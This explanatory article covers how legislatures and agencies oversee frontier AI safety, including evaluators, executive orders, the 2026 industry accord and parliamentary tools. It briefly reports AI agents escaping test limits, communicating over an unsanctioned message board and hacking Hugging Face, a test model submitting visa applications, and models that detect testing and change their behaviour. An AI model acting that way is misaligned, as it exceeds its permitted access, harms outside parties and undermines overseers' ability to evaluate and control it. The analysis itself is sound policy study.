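# AI safety oversight in democratic institutions

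## What democratic oversight of AI safety means

Democratic oversight of AI safety is the control that elected legislatures, and the bodies they create, exercise over decisions about the dangers of advanced AI. Those decisions mostly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Laws usually identify these models by the computing power used to train them; the European Union's AI Act of 2024 set its threshold at 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The companies that train them are called frontier developers, and most have their headquarters in the United States or China. Legislators worry about catastrophic risk, the risk of mass casualties or very large damage. Someone might use a model to help build a biological or chemical weapon or to launch cyberattacks on hospitals and power grids, or a model might escape the control of the people running it.

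Incidents so far have been far from catastrophic, but they have made the last of these harder to dismiss. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Britain's minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan (2026), told Parliament in September that several times over the summer AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little human involvement) had taken consequential actions that their operators had not intended. He also cited government tests of cyber skills, in which the tasks that frontier models could finish reliably had been getting twice as long every five months since late 2024.

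### The chain of delegation

Oversight means the power to demand information from decision-makers, judge their conduct and attach consequences to it. A body that can't attach consequences is mostly limited to commenting on what decision-makers do.

Democracies exercise this power through a chain of delegation. Voters elect a legislature to make law for a few years. The legislature has neither the time nor the skill to test models, so it passes a statute that gives an agency a task, powers and a budget. In parliamentary systems, a minister answers to the legislature for the agency. The agency relies on evaluators, the people or organisations, public or private, that test models or check a developer's safety practices. At the end of the chain, the company decides day to day what to train and when to release it, within whatever limits the law sets. This arrangement is awkward because the company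 knows most about its model and voters know least, so anyone who delegates power has to learn how it was used from someone better informed.

Three public bodies do most of the testing or enforcement in the cases that matter most:

- CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the US government's AI testing body, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In October 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, though the older abbreviation survives on its own pages.
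- The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which the British government launched in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is a state research organisation that tests frontier models, often before their release.
- The EU AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act against companies offering general-purpose models. The Commission set it up by a decision of 24 January 2024, according to the OECD.

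Their tasks differ more than their names suggest. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists among the center's duties both testing for risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The second duty gives an evaluator a reason to be careful about what it finds. The EU's list of risks is wider. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported that makers of the most advanced models must address loss of human control and cybersecurity, as well as harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, which need not be catastrophic.

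Evaluators are accountable to the agency, and the agency is accountable to the legislature. Legislative committees hold hearings, courts decide whether the agency has exceeded or neglected its powers, and voters can remove the politicians responsible. *A democratic vision for AI governance and safety*, a Westminster Foundation for Democracy brief from around the time of the 2023 AI Safety Summit, adds some less visible tools. Members of parliament can request records on security problems, test company testimony by cross-examining outside experts, and scrutinize budgets to check that regulators have enough money to do their work.

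British politics in the autumn of 2026 shows how much of this can happen without an AI statute. In July, several OpenAI agents got past the limits of a test, communicating through an unsanctioned message board, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. On 4 September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan about the incident. In her letter (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026), she asked what reporting requirements covered such incidents and whether voluntary commitments from developers were still sufficient. She gave him two weeks to reply and said she meant to publish the exchange. He made a statement to Parliament three days later. On 23 September, Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, who chairs a different committee, and welcomed his plan for a hearing on AI security.

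Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November 2026. The report identified ten gaps in the British framework, including the lack of mandatory incident reporting and of any power to halt a model's deployment. It concluded that the Government, "accountable to Parliament", must decide which risks society should accept.

Within four months of the incident, Parliament had asked questions, received some answers and reached a judgement. It had imposed no consequences, because a select committee can only make recommendations. Its information also depended on the goodwill of the people under scrutiny. For example, the incidents in Narayan's statement included some that OpenAI and Anthropic had chosen to report.

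### Four tests of whether oversight is embedded

Oversight is embedded when it would survive a change of minister or a dispute with a powerful company. This depends on legal authority, access to information, funding and staff that nobody can withdraw at will, and a route of appeal.

Legal authority means a statute lets the body demand something and penalise a refusal. The EU AI Office has had this authority over frontier developers since 2 August 2026. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents (Article 91), evaluate a model and obtain access to it (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101), according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million. AISI has no comparable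 powers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it cannot compel a company to share a model and relies on developers' goodwill.

Governments can get very good access to information without a law requiring it. In May 2026, NIST (2026) described agreements under which developers frequently gave CAISI models with safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators could see what the underlying models can do. The agreements also supported testing in classified settings. Voluntary access is less dependable when a developer has a reason to refuse. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when public and company assessments of a model differ. A statute helps, but it does not by itself keep regulators informed.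 高 reported that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face intrusion from a company blog post and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

CAISI offers the clearest warning about money and staff. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, put its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The government hired and fired a director within days in April, and the next one resigned after a few months. The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed, and by August members of Congress were asking why. Some public work continues, including a NIST draft guide to one kind of evaluation, which is open for public comment until February 2027. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials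 to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. Some observers think closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. They may be right, but both would be at the president's discretion, which this test is meant to rule out.

The EU AI Office is stronger in its legal powers than in its staffing. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its model evaluation unit had 36 staff when its new powers took effect. AISI, by contrast, has more technical capacity than institutional security. It has found dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, and has drawn strong technical people into government at lower salaries than companies pay. Yet a new prime minister was able to move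 the institute to another department in July 2026 as part of a wider Whitehall reshuffle.

A company that thinks an oversight agency's decision is wrong needs a court or tribunal that can overturn it, partly out of fairness and partly because an agency that nobody can challenge is easy to misuse. In the EU, the Court of Justice can review and cancel the Commission's fines. People outside the company also need a way to object when the agency does too little. 高 noted that the Commission opened three channels for this in August: one for complaints from anyone who suspects a breach, one for firms that build on another company's model, and a confidential one for whistleblowers. A complaint is weaker than an appeal because the agency may look into it and do nothing, but it puts the matter on record.

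A hypothetical case shows how the tests work together. Suppose a prime minister announces a Model Testing Office. It has sixty excellent engineers on two-year contracts, a budget from her own department and signed agreements with four developers, but Parliament passes no statute. In its first year, the office finds several weaknesses, and the developers fix them. In its second year, it concludes that a new model gives real help to someone trying to make a virus spread more easily. The developer's team disagrees, and the company releases the model on schedule.

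The office has no legal authority to stop or delay the release. Its access came from an agreement, and a developer that dislikes the finding can decline to renew. If the office publishes, it may lose access to the other three developers too, so its engineers have a reason to keep quiet. The prime minister can let the contracts lapse without a vote. The office has made no decision that a court could review, so the company has no way to get a wrong finding overturned, and a citizen who thinks the office has been too lenient has nowhere to complain. The first year's work still has value, because expertise without a statute can prevent a good deal of harm as long as everyone agrees. The four tests measure how much oversight remains when they stop agreeing.

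### Three neighbouring subjects

A company's board can also stop a dangerous release. But its duties are to the company, its owners or its founding charter, and it does not have to explain its decisions to any legislature unless a law requires it. In October 2026, Narayan told developers in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system". He had no statutory power to halt a deployment, so he was appealing to the companies' own judgement. The voluntary safety pact that President Trump asked AI companies to join in September, with a call for "tremendous self-policing", also relies on their judgement.

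Governments' own use of AI raises separate questions, such as whether an official may rely on a model to assess a benefit claim or watch a crowd. The British government has used frontier AI to find and fix over a thousand potential weaknesses in its own computer systems, according to the Cabinet Office. Parliament may well want to scrutinise that programme, but it would learn little about how frontier developers train their models, because the government is a customer of those developers.

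A developer might consult the public on how its models should behave, for example by asking thousands of people whether its chatbot should give opinions on abortion, and then train the chatbot accordingly. This can make the chatbot's behavior more representative of public opinion, but the developer picks the questions and is free to ignore the answers. A citizens' assembly, a randomly chosen group that studies a problem and proposes policy, comes closer to oversight if a parliament convenes it and has to respond. WFD suggests that parliaments try citizens' assemblies.

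### Guardrails, triggers and standing review bodies

Most designs for AI oversight combine a few basic instruments, and civil aviation has long experience with them.

A guardrail is a legal duty or limit that applies all the time. Airlines must inspect and service their aircraft at set intervals whether or not anything has gone wrong, and an aircraft that misses a required inspection may not fly. A duty on frontier developers to publish a safety framework would work the same way, as would a standing duty to report near misses. Aviation has collected near-miss reports systematically since the 1970s, and the Cabinet Office said in October that Britain would study near-miss reporting for AI.

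A trigger is a condition fixed in advance that sets off a stated consequence, such as a review, a report or a halt. The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX only loosely fits this definition, because no rule set how many crashes would require it. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. China's regulator grounded the type the day after the second crash, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did so two days later. Each regulator had to decide in public, with a large manufacturer's business at stake. The start of an accident investigation comes closer to the definition, because American law requires the National Transportation Safety Board to investigate civil air accidents whether or not government officials want it to.

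The National Transportation Safety Board is a standing review body, meaning a permanent body that examines risks or decisions and reports on them, whoever is in office. It determines causes, publishes them and recommends changes, but it cannot ground an aircraft or fine an airline. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can do both, and it must reply to the board's recommendations. Because the board is separate from the FAA, it can also examine the FAA's own mistakes. After the 737 MAX crashes, it faulted assumptions about how pilots would react that the FAA had accepted when it certified the aircraft.

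## The case for placing AI safety under law, and the objections

Aviation's inspection duties, groundings and accident investigations all rest on statutes. The argument for giving AI safety the same footing has four premises:

1. Frontier developers impose risks on people who have not agreed to bear them.
2. People who bear such risks should have a say in them, through institutions that answer to them.
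3. Company promises and executive orders are too easy to drop to provide that say.
4. Legislatures, and the bodies they create, can do better.

A person can accept the first two premises and still reject the conclusion. Most of the disagreement in 2026 has been about the last two, and there is also more evidence about them.

### Risks that other people bear

Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in the test from which OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026, and the US State Department had not agreed to help with one of Anthropic's tests. In October, *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reported a department spokesman's account that a model under test had submitted visa applications. Neither incident came near a catastrophe, but in both, someone outside the company had to deal with the result of its experiment.

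One objection is that everyone imposes risks on strangers. Drivers endanger pedestrians and chemical plants endanger their neighbours, and nobody asks each pedestrian for consent. If every affected person had a veto, almost nothing would get built. Holding AI back also harms people, such as a patient whose disease a later model might have helped treat.

This is right about individual consent, but driving is a poor example of private discretion, because legislatures decide who may drive, how fast and with what insurance. The patient's case also points towards a public decision. Somebody has to weigh her interest in faster progress against other people's interest in not being harmed, and a company that profits from the progress is badly placed to do that.

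A narrower objection is that liability law is already enough, because a company that must pay for the harm it causes has a reason to be careful. That works for harms the company can afford. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion runs a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is $500 million, a twentieth of the total. A developer that followed only its financial interest would spend far too little on prevention.

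### A say through accountable institutions

In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) applies several standards from political theory to existing ways of governing AI. Legitimacy requires reasons that the people bound by a decision could accept. Accountability means, in effect, being subject to oversight. Non-domination, an idea from the philosopher Philip Pettit, requires that nobody hold an uncontrolled power to interfere arbitrarily in other people's lives. A careful developer that is free to become careless fails this standard even if it never harms anyone.

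Rost's comparison also suggests that a legal setting is not enough to ensure accountability. In US state courts, defendants cannot inspect a proprietary program that helps determine their sentences. By contrast, he rates the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) accountability as strong, because it reviews AI-enabled medical devices before sale, publishes its reasons and can order recalls. Rost acknowledges that these are one analyst's ratings, but the two cases differ regardless of the ratings, because the FDA has a mandate and powers, while no single authority is responsible for sentencing software.

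A presidential decision on AI is not enough, even though Americans elect the president, because an election gives voters one choice every four years across every issue at once. Between elections, a president can make or reverse an AI policy without explaining it to anyone who has the power to block it. A legislature includes the government's opponents, holds hearings and has to vote on a text. House Speaker Mike Johnson attended the White House meeting on the September 2026 AI accord, but the House did not have to approve the accord.

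People outside the United States present a harder problem. Only about 4% of the world's people live there, so if bearing a risk earns someone a say, Congress leaves out nearly everyone, and no national law can fully fix this. A Kenyan has no vote for Congress and no seat on a developer's board, but a public statute at least gives her government something to copy or negotiate over. The objection is a good argument for adding international agreements to national laws, but a weak one for leaving the decision to six companies.

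### How companies' promises have held up

Companies that made safety commitments at the White House in 2023 intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, according to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023). In June 2026 OpenAI was still asking Congress for a federal framework.

AI companies made a later round of promises in connection with a 2024 summit in Seoul, committing to publish safety frameworks, which are company policies for identifying and managing catastrophic risks. Twelve companies published frameworks, which outsiders could then grade. Six others, including France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu AI, made the commitment but did not publish one.

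In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, covering how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and assigns responsibility for them. A framework could score from 0%, for no mention, to 100% on each criterion. The median overall score was 18%, and the Canadian company Cohere came last with 8%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so an impossible standard doesn't fully explain the low scores.

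The sample included all six companies that later signed the White House accord. xAI, now part of SpaceX, appears under its own name.

| Company | Overall score | Risk governance score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 23% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 20% |
| Best practice on every criterion | 54% | 75% |

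The companies scored especially poorly on independent internal oversight. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was 0%, and seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and left it unclear who would make the final decision.

Some commitments also became weaker. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded those thresholds on cyber evaluations, and in August it published a final framework without them.

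The scores measure what companies wrote down, and a company may behave better or worse than its documents suggest. The benchmark is deliberately demanding, since it includes practices that older industries took decades to develop. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, the Abu Dhabi company that came third, and Anthropic has since replaced the version of its framework that the researchers scored. Even so, many of the companies' commitments are too vague to be useful to outsiders, who cannot tell whether a company has broken them.

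Companies can fairly reply that they need room to revise their safety commitments, because nobody in 2024 knew what the models of 2026 would be able to do. But when a company gives no reasons for a change, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it is a sensible revision or a weakening of the commitment. Legislators revise statutes too, but somebody has to propose the change in public and win a vote on it.

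### Executive orders and the accord of 2026

A president's order binds federal agencies and sometimes companies, but the next president can cancel it without a vote in Congress. In October 2023 President Biden signed an order that required AI companies to share safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked it less than fifteen months later, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported.

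Statutes can fail as well. Congress can repeal them, or leave them in force and deny an agency the money it needs. But repeal takes a majority in both chambers, which gives opponents time to organise. This advantage is modest, and it matters most in the first weeks of a new administration.

**The June order.** Trump has also made his own AI policy mostly by executive order. One order, in December 2025, concerned displacing state AI laws, and the law firm Lathrop GPM describes it as related to the order he signed in June 2026. Trump was due to sign a version of the June order on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a briefing by the lobbying firm BGR. Fortune (2026) reported that he told reporters he did not want to get in the way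 of America's lead over China. He signed an order on 2 June without a ceremony. BGR called it a scaled-back version of the May draft, but Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026) described it as nearly identical to a leaked draft, so it is unclear what the delay changed.

Under the White House's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. Because the threshold depends only on cyber capabilities, a model that was poor at hacking but unusually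 helpful to someone designing a pathogen would not be covered.

Agencies had 60 days to design the scheme. On 3 and 4 August, the White House reviewed the finished framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026).

**The September accord.** On 29 September, Trump signed an accord with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, an Associated Press report by Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), described four voluntary steps. Among other things, each company would set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor to assess them, and have a board committee review the results. The accord left open the possibility of turning the steps into law "over time". Trump called it "morally binding". Earlier that day he had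 promised that the government would not limit AI development or support calls for "guardrails".

Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The announcement left its powers unclear (The News International, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) relayed a report that the task force would have 120 days to examine both the risks and the opportunities of AI. Curi (2026) wrote in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that it had to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions".

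The visa incident prompted the task force's first action, a warning to AI companies about slow notification and inadequate correction. On 15 October it held its first official meeting and adopted its charter, which started the 120-day clock that ends in February 2027. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". One of its vice chairs, the defence undersecretary Emil Michael, will build a system for companies to report hacks and other failures. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules.

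On 3 December the task force and the six companies set deadlines for the accord. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. By the same date, the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance, according to White House wording reproduced in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

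Very little in this sequence legally binds developers. The June order binds the agencies it instructs and tells the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting AI-assisted hacking, which was already a crime. It does not require companies to share their models. Companies promised to meet the 31 December deadline but are not legally required to do so. The binding duties specific to frontier developers come from state laws such as California's SB 53, which allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own published framework.

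The accord still has a reasonable defence. Shri Narayanan, a professor of electrical and computer engineering at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that it balanced regulation with the freedom needed for innovation, including innovation in safety. BGR had defended the June order in similar terms, as "a workable starting point". The dates support them on speed. The companies had agreed deadlines nine weeks after signing, and the first deadlines fall about three months after signing. Congress would struggle to match that. The accord also got six companies, several of them direct rivals, to agree to the same text. Some of its steps, such as an external auditor and a board committee, address a weakness in risk governance, on which four of the six signatories scored below 25% in the study by Stelling and colleagues.

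It is less clear how much the companies gave up. Rugaber and colleagues noted that some were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university as Narayanan, was sceptical of putting so much faith in self-policing after the summer's hacking incidents. The accord will probably do some good while the companies and the president both want it to, but it does not require a company to act on its auditor's findings.

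### Whether legislatures can do better

Showing that promises are weak doesn't show that laws would be better. Four objections deserve an answer.

**Expertise.** Few legislators could evaluate a frontier model, and most people with the skills to do so work for AI companies. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, says a government evaluator needs access to models, testing methods and technical talent. Hiring from the companies brings in talent but creates a revolving door, so she recommends conflict-of-interest rules and cooling-off periods. A draft House bill implied funding of about $100 million a year for CAISI. She expects the main constraint to be a shortage of staff, more than of computing power.

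Legislators don't need to be technical experts or test AI systems themselves, though. The FDA has authorised more than 1,250 AI-enabled devices, most of them for radiology, under powers that Congress gave it. Britain's AISI shows that a government can also recruit people who understand frontier models.

Rost raises the deeper difficulty that some recent models can detect when someone is testing them and change their behaviour, so even an expert with full access may reach the wrong conclusion. But a company's own safety team faces the same problem, which is a reason to expect less from testing in general but no particular reason to leave it to developers.

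**Politicisation.** Elected politicians care about things other than safety, such as local data centre jobs or a donor's views. They may also support or oppose AI rules to show party loyalty. CGTN reported that Sacks attacked "woke" Washington politicians when arguing against regulation. A safety agency could then change direction after every election, which would make it hard for companies to plan.

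Politics already affects the present arrangement. One adviser's concerns reportedly helped stop an executive order on the day it was due to be signed. A statute can give the head of an agency a fixed term and require the agency to give written reasons for its decisions, which makes sudden reversals harder and more visible. It can't remove politics, and legislators can write bad politics into the statute itself. The case for legislation here is only that more people have to agree before the policy changes.

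**Abuse of state power.** A government could use its power to block dangerous models against models whose answers it dislikes. An official might delay a critic's product, or demand changes to what a chatbot tells people about an election as a condition of approval. Khan accepts that keeping "a single government censor" out of the release process is a legitimate value, although it means giving up the system's only way to block a release outright. This is probably the most serious of the four objections, because abuse of the power would damage the institutions that are supposed to control it.

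But officials have power over companies even without a statute. In October, the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force told developers that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". No AI statute defined the failure or the penalty, or gave companies a way to appeal. The companies also want government support for their data centres, so they have good reason to comply with demands whose limits they don't know. Under Pettit's standard of non-domination, such open-ended power is wrong even when officials use it well.

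A narrow statute would give a hostile official fewer ways to abuse stop orders, which are binding government orders to halt the training, use or release of a model. It could list the only permitted grounds for an order and let a court overturn one. It could also include a sunset clause, which ends the power to issue orders on a set date unless the legislature renews it. These limits would not restrain a government that ignores its courts, but an accord would not restrain one either.

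In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, estimated that the length of task AI models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to complete it, and METR looks for the length at which a model succeeds half the time.

Suppose a legislature takes 18 months to turn a warning into a working rule. If the amount of work frontier models can do keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will double five times in that period, a 32-fold increase. A model that could do one day's work when drafting began would have successors that could do 32 working days' worth, more than six weeks, by the time the rule took effect.

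The result depends heavily on the doubling time. At the five months that the British government reported for cyber tasks, the same delay would produce roughly a 12-fold increase. A model that can work 32 times as long is also not necessarily 32 times as dangerous. But under either estimate, a law that described in detail the frontier models of its drafting period would be badly out of date when it took effect.

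The usual reply is that a legislature should set the aims and leave the details to an agency. The statute might require developers to test for catastrophic risks before release, and let the agency decide which models to test and which tests to use. If the agency revised those decisions every six months, models would improve about threefold between revisions on METR's trend, which is much easier to manage than 32-fold.

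However, delegation also causes delays. In 2022 Congress required operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents, and left much of the detail to an agency. Khan notes that four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident. Agencies that write binding rules usually have to publish a draft, invite comments and justify the result. Khan defends those steps because they protect the public from rules that companies shape in private, and protect companies from arbitrary changes. A legislature that wants speed therefore has to put deadlines for the agency in the statute, along with a fallback rule that applies if the agency misses one. The June order gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary scheme. A binding scheme would reasonably take longer, but it doesn't have to take four years.

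### OpenAI's blueprint and the missing tests

The frontier developer OpenAI has endorsed much of this argument. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), released on the day Trump signed the June order, argues that decisions about frontier risks should go through "representative government" and that the world needs more than voluntary commitments.

The blueprint asks Congress to build on state laws in California, New York and Illinois. Developers would have to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and hire an independent auditor every year. Congress would also make CAISI permanent, with its own statutory authority and funding. Once CAISI had enough capacity, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before public release. With this framework in place, federal law would preempt, or displace, state laws on the same risks.

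The evaluation would be mandatory, but the developer would still decide whether to release the model. CAISI could recommend changes but not require them, and the developer would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed its deadline for lack of staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty.

Khan reviews the blueprint provision by provision, and her main complaint is that its most important duties rely on tests that do not yet exist. There is no agreed way to measure loss of control, or progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. OpenAI proposes that CAISI develop the methods with developers and other experts. Khan accepts that the companies' knowledge is necessary, but wants CAISI, as the public body, to keep final authorship, because companies that shape the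 tests could end up shaping the law. This is one route to regulatory capture, in which an industry steers its own regulator.

Her criticism is strongest on loss of control and self-improvement. A legislature could start with cyber capabilities, where CAISI and AISI already run tests that find real problems, even though experts haven't agreed on a common standard. It would still need to define "severe risk", which the blueprint leaves undefined even though its evaluation, liability and whistleblower provisions all depend on the term.

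The release rule is a more basic weakness, because CAISI, like the hypothetical Model Testing Office, would be unable to stop a dangerous release. CAISI's published findings may embarrass the company, and a court may later make it pay, but as Khan points out, neither would undo a catastrophe. The missed-deadline rule makes this worse, because the evaluator would have the least influence when it was most overloaded. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission. Anthropic's rival proposal, published eight days later, would let the government block or reverse a release.

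She also worries about the order in which Congress might act. It could preempt state laws with a single vote, while developing the tests and training enough qualified auditors would take years. If preemption came first, developers would be released from their existing state duties before the federal replacements worked. Other parts of the federal system could move quickly. Congress could model a disclosure law on the safety frameworks and reports that companies already publish, and whistleblower protections on well-tested ones in financial regulation.

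## What legislatures can do themselves

A legislature that leaves the details of AI safety to an agency can still hold hearings, issue subpoenas, set budgets, confirm officials, demand reports, and amend or end the agency's mandate. In the United States, Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterms and will gain subpoena power on 3 January 2027, as Hendrix and Jackson note in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (2026). President Trump stays in office and opposes new restrictions on AI companies. NPR's *Back in the majority, Democrats have plans for a long list* (2026) predicted many investigations and little major legislation, so the tools that don't need the president's signature will matter most.

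### Hearings and subpoenas

A hearing puts claims on the public record and lets legislators ask follow-up questions. *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026) reports that on 5 October 2026, former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind told the New York City Council about a reckless culture at those companies. One of them, the engineer Jacob Coxon, thought it more likely than not that humanity would lose control of AI systems. Staff from four AI companies told the council they were focused on safety, but *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the companies could not say how big the risk was.

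That was probably the most useful thing the council learned, because a company that can't estimate a risk can't credibly promise that it is small. The council could not determine from the hearing who was right about the companies' culture, because it would have needed internal documents and people able to interpret them.

Legislators can also put precise questions to companies in writing. In September, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions about the Hugging Face intrusion. Stanciuc's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (2026) reported that he thought it reckless that testing had continued after the company detected the behaviour. Other senators also sent questions, which ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI* (2026) took as a sign of growing concern in Washington. But a letter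 is only a request, so a company can answer the easy questions and skip the others.

A subpoena turns a committee's request into a legal order. Congress recognises no general exemption for trade secrets, so a committee could demand a developer's test results, its incident logs or the emails of the team that approved a release. If the company refused, a 1978 law would let the Senate ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena. The law does not cover federal officials who refuse on the government's behalf. Congress can also refer a refusal for prosecution as contempt, but the referral goes to the Justice Department, which answers to the president. Congress is therefore better able to get documents from OpenAI than from CAISI. Even when Congress can sue, the courts are slow. A House committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019 and did not interview him until June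 2021.

A recent dispute with the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, shows how much officials can bargain over the terms of their testimony. Senators expected Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about the chipmaker Nvidia at a public hearing on 10 December. After negotiating with the Senate Banking Committee, he agreed to a closed-door interview (Zimmermann, *Lutnick agrees to closed-door Senate banking committee interview*, 2026). Senator Maria Cantwell then asked for a joint public hearing on 17 December (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Requests Senate Banking & Commerce Committees Jointly Convene Public Hearing*, 2026). Officials may well answer more frankly in a closed interview, but voters can't judge their answers.

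Parliaments elsewhere find it harder to compel testimony, because most frontier developers are outside their jurisdiction. Mark Zuckerberg repeatedly declined to appear before a British parliamentary committee in 2018. Even within the UK, the House of Commons has few practical penalties for witnesses who refuse. In 2019 it found the political strategist Dominic Cummings in contempt for refusing to give evidence and admonished him.

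### Budgets, appointments, reports and mandates

Congress reconsiders agency budgets every year, even when it does nothing else about AI. It could raise CAISI's funding above the current $10 million, reserve part of the money for tests of biological risks, or forbid particular uses of it. More money would help CAISI hire, but it would not entitle CAISI to see a model that a developer wanted to withhold. Cutting an evaluator's budget is a poor way to discipline it, because the cuts mostly hurt the people who rely on its tests.

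Confirmation gives senators one good chance to extract promises, for example that a nominee will testify every quarter. The Senate votes on the Secretary of Commerce and the director of NIST, but not on the head of CAISI. It also doesn't vote on most White House advisers, who by long custom rarely testify. If the administration does move three of CAISI's senior officials to the White House, Congress will find it harder to question them.

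Legislatures probably underuse mandatory reports. In 2024, the Senate AI Working Group, four senators who wrote a roadmap for AI policy, only encouraged the executive to keep Congress informed about its AI activities. Two years later, the White House showed its voluntary testing framework to a handful of companies without publishing the details. More than two dozen advocates from left and right asked for its terms, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain it, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026). If a reporting duty had already been in law, Congress could have had the document without a lawsuit.

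Agencies often file required reports late, and a report can comply with the law while containing very little. Listing the required facts in the statute helps. For CAISI, these might include how many models it tested, how long before release it received them, and which findings the developer disputed.

The power to amend or end a mandate is the strongest of these tools and the hardest to use. Since the Supreme Court decided *INS v. Chadha* in 1983, Congress can no longer cancel an agency's decision by a resolution of its own. It has to pass a law, which the president can veto. In a letter, the Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026) put the Democrats' likely maximum at 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 votes usually needed to end debate on a bill and 11 short of the 67 needed to override a veto. A sunset clause eases this problem because the power ends without a vote. In Britain, the government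 normally controls the Commons, which last rejected delegated legislation in 1979.

### Standing, select and joint committees

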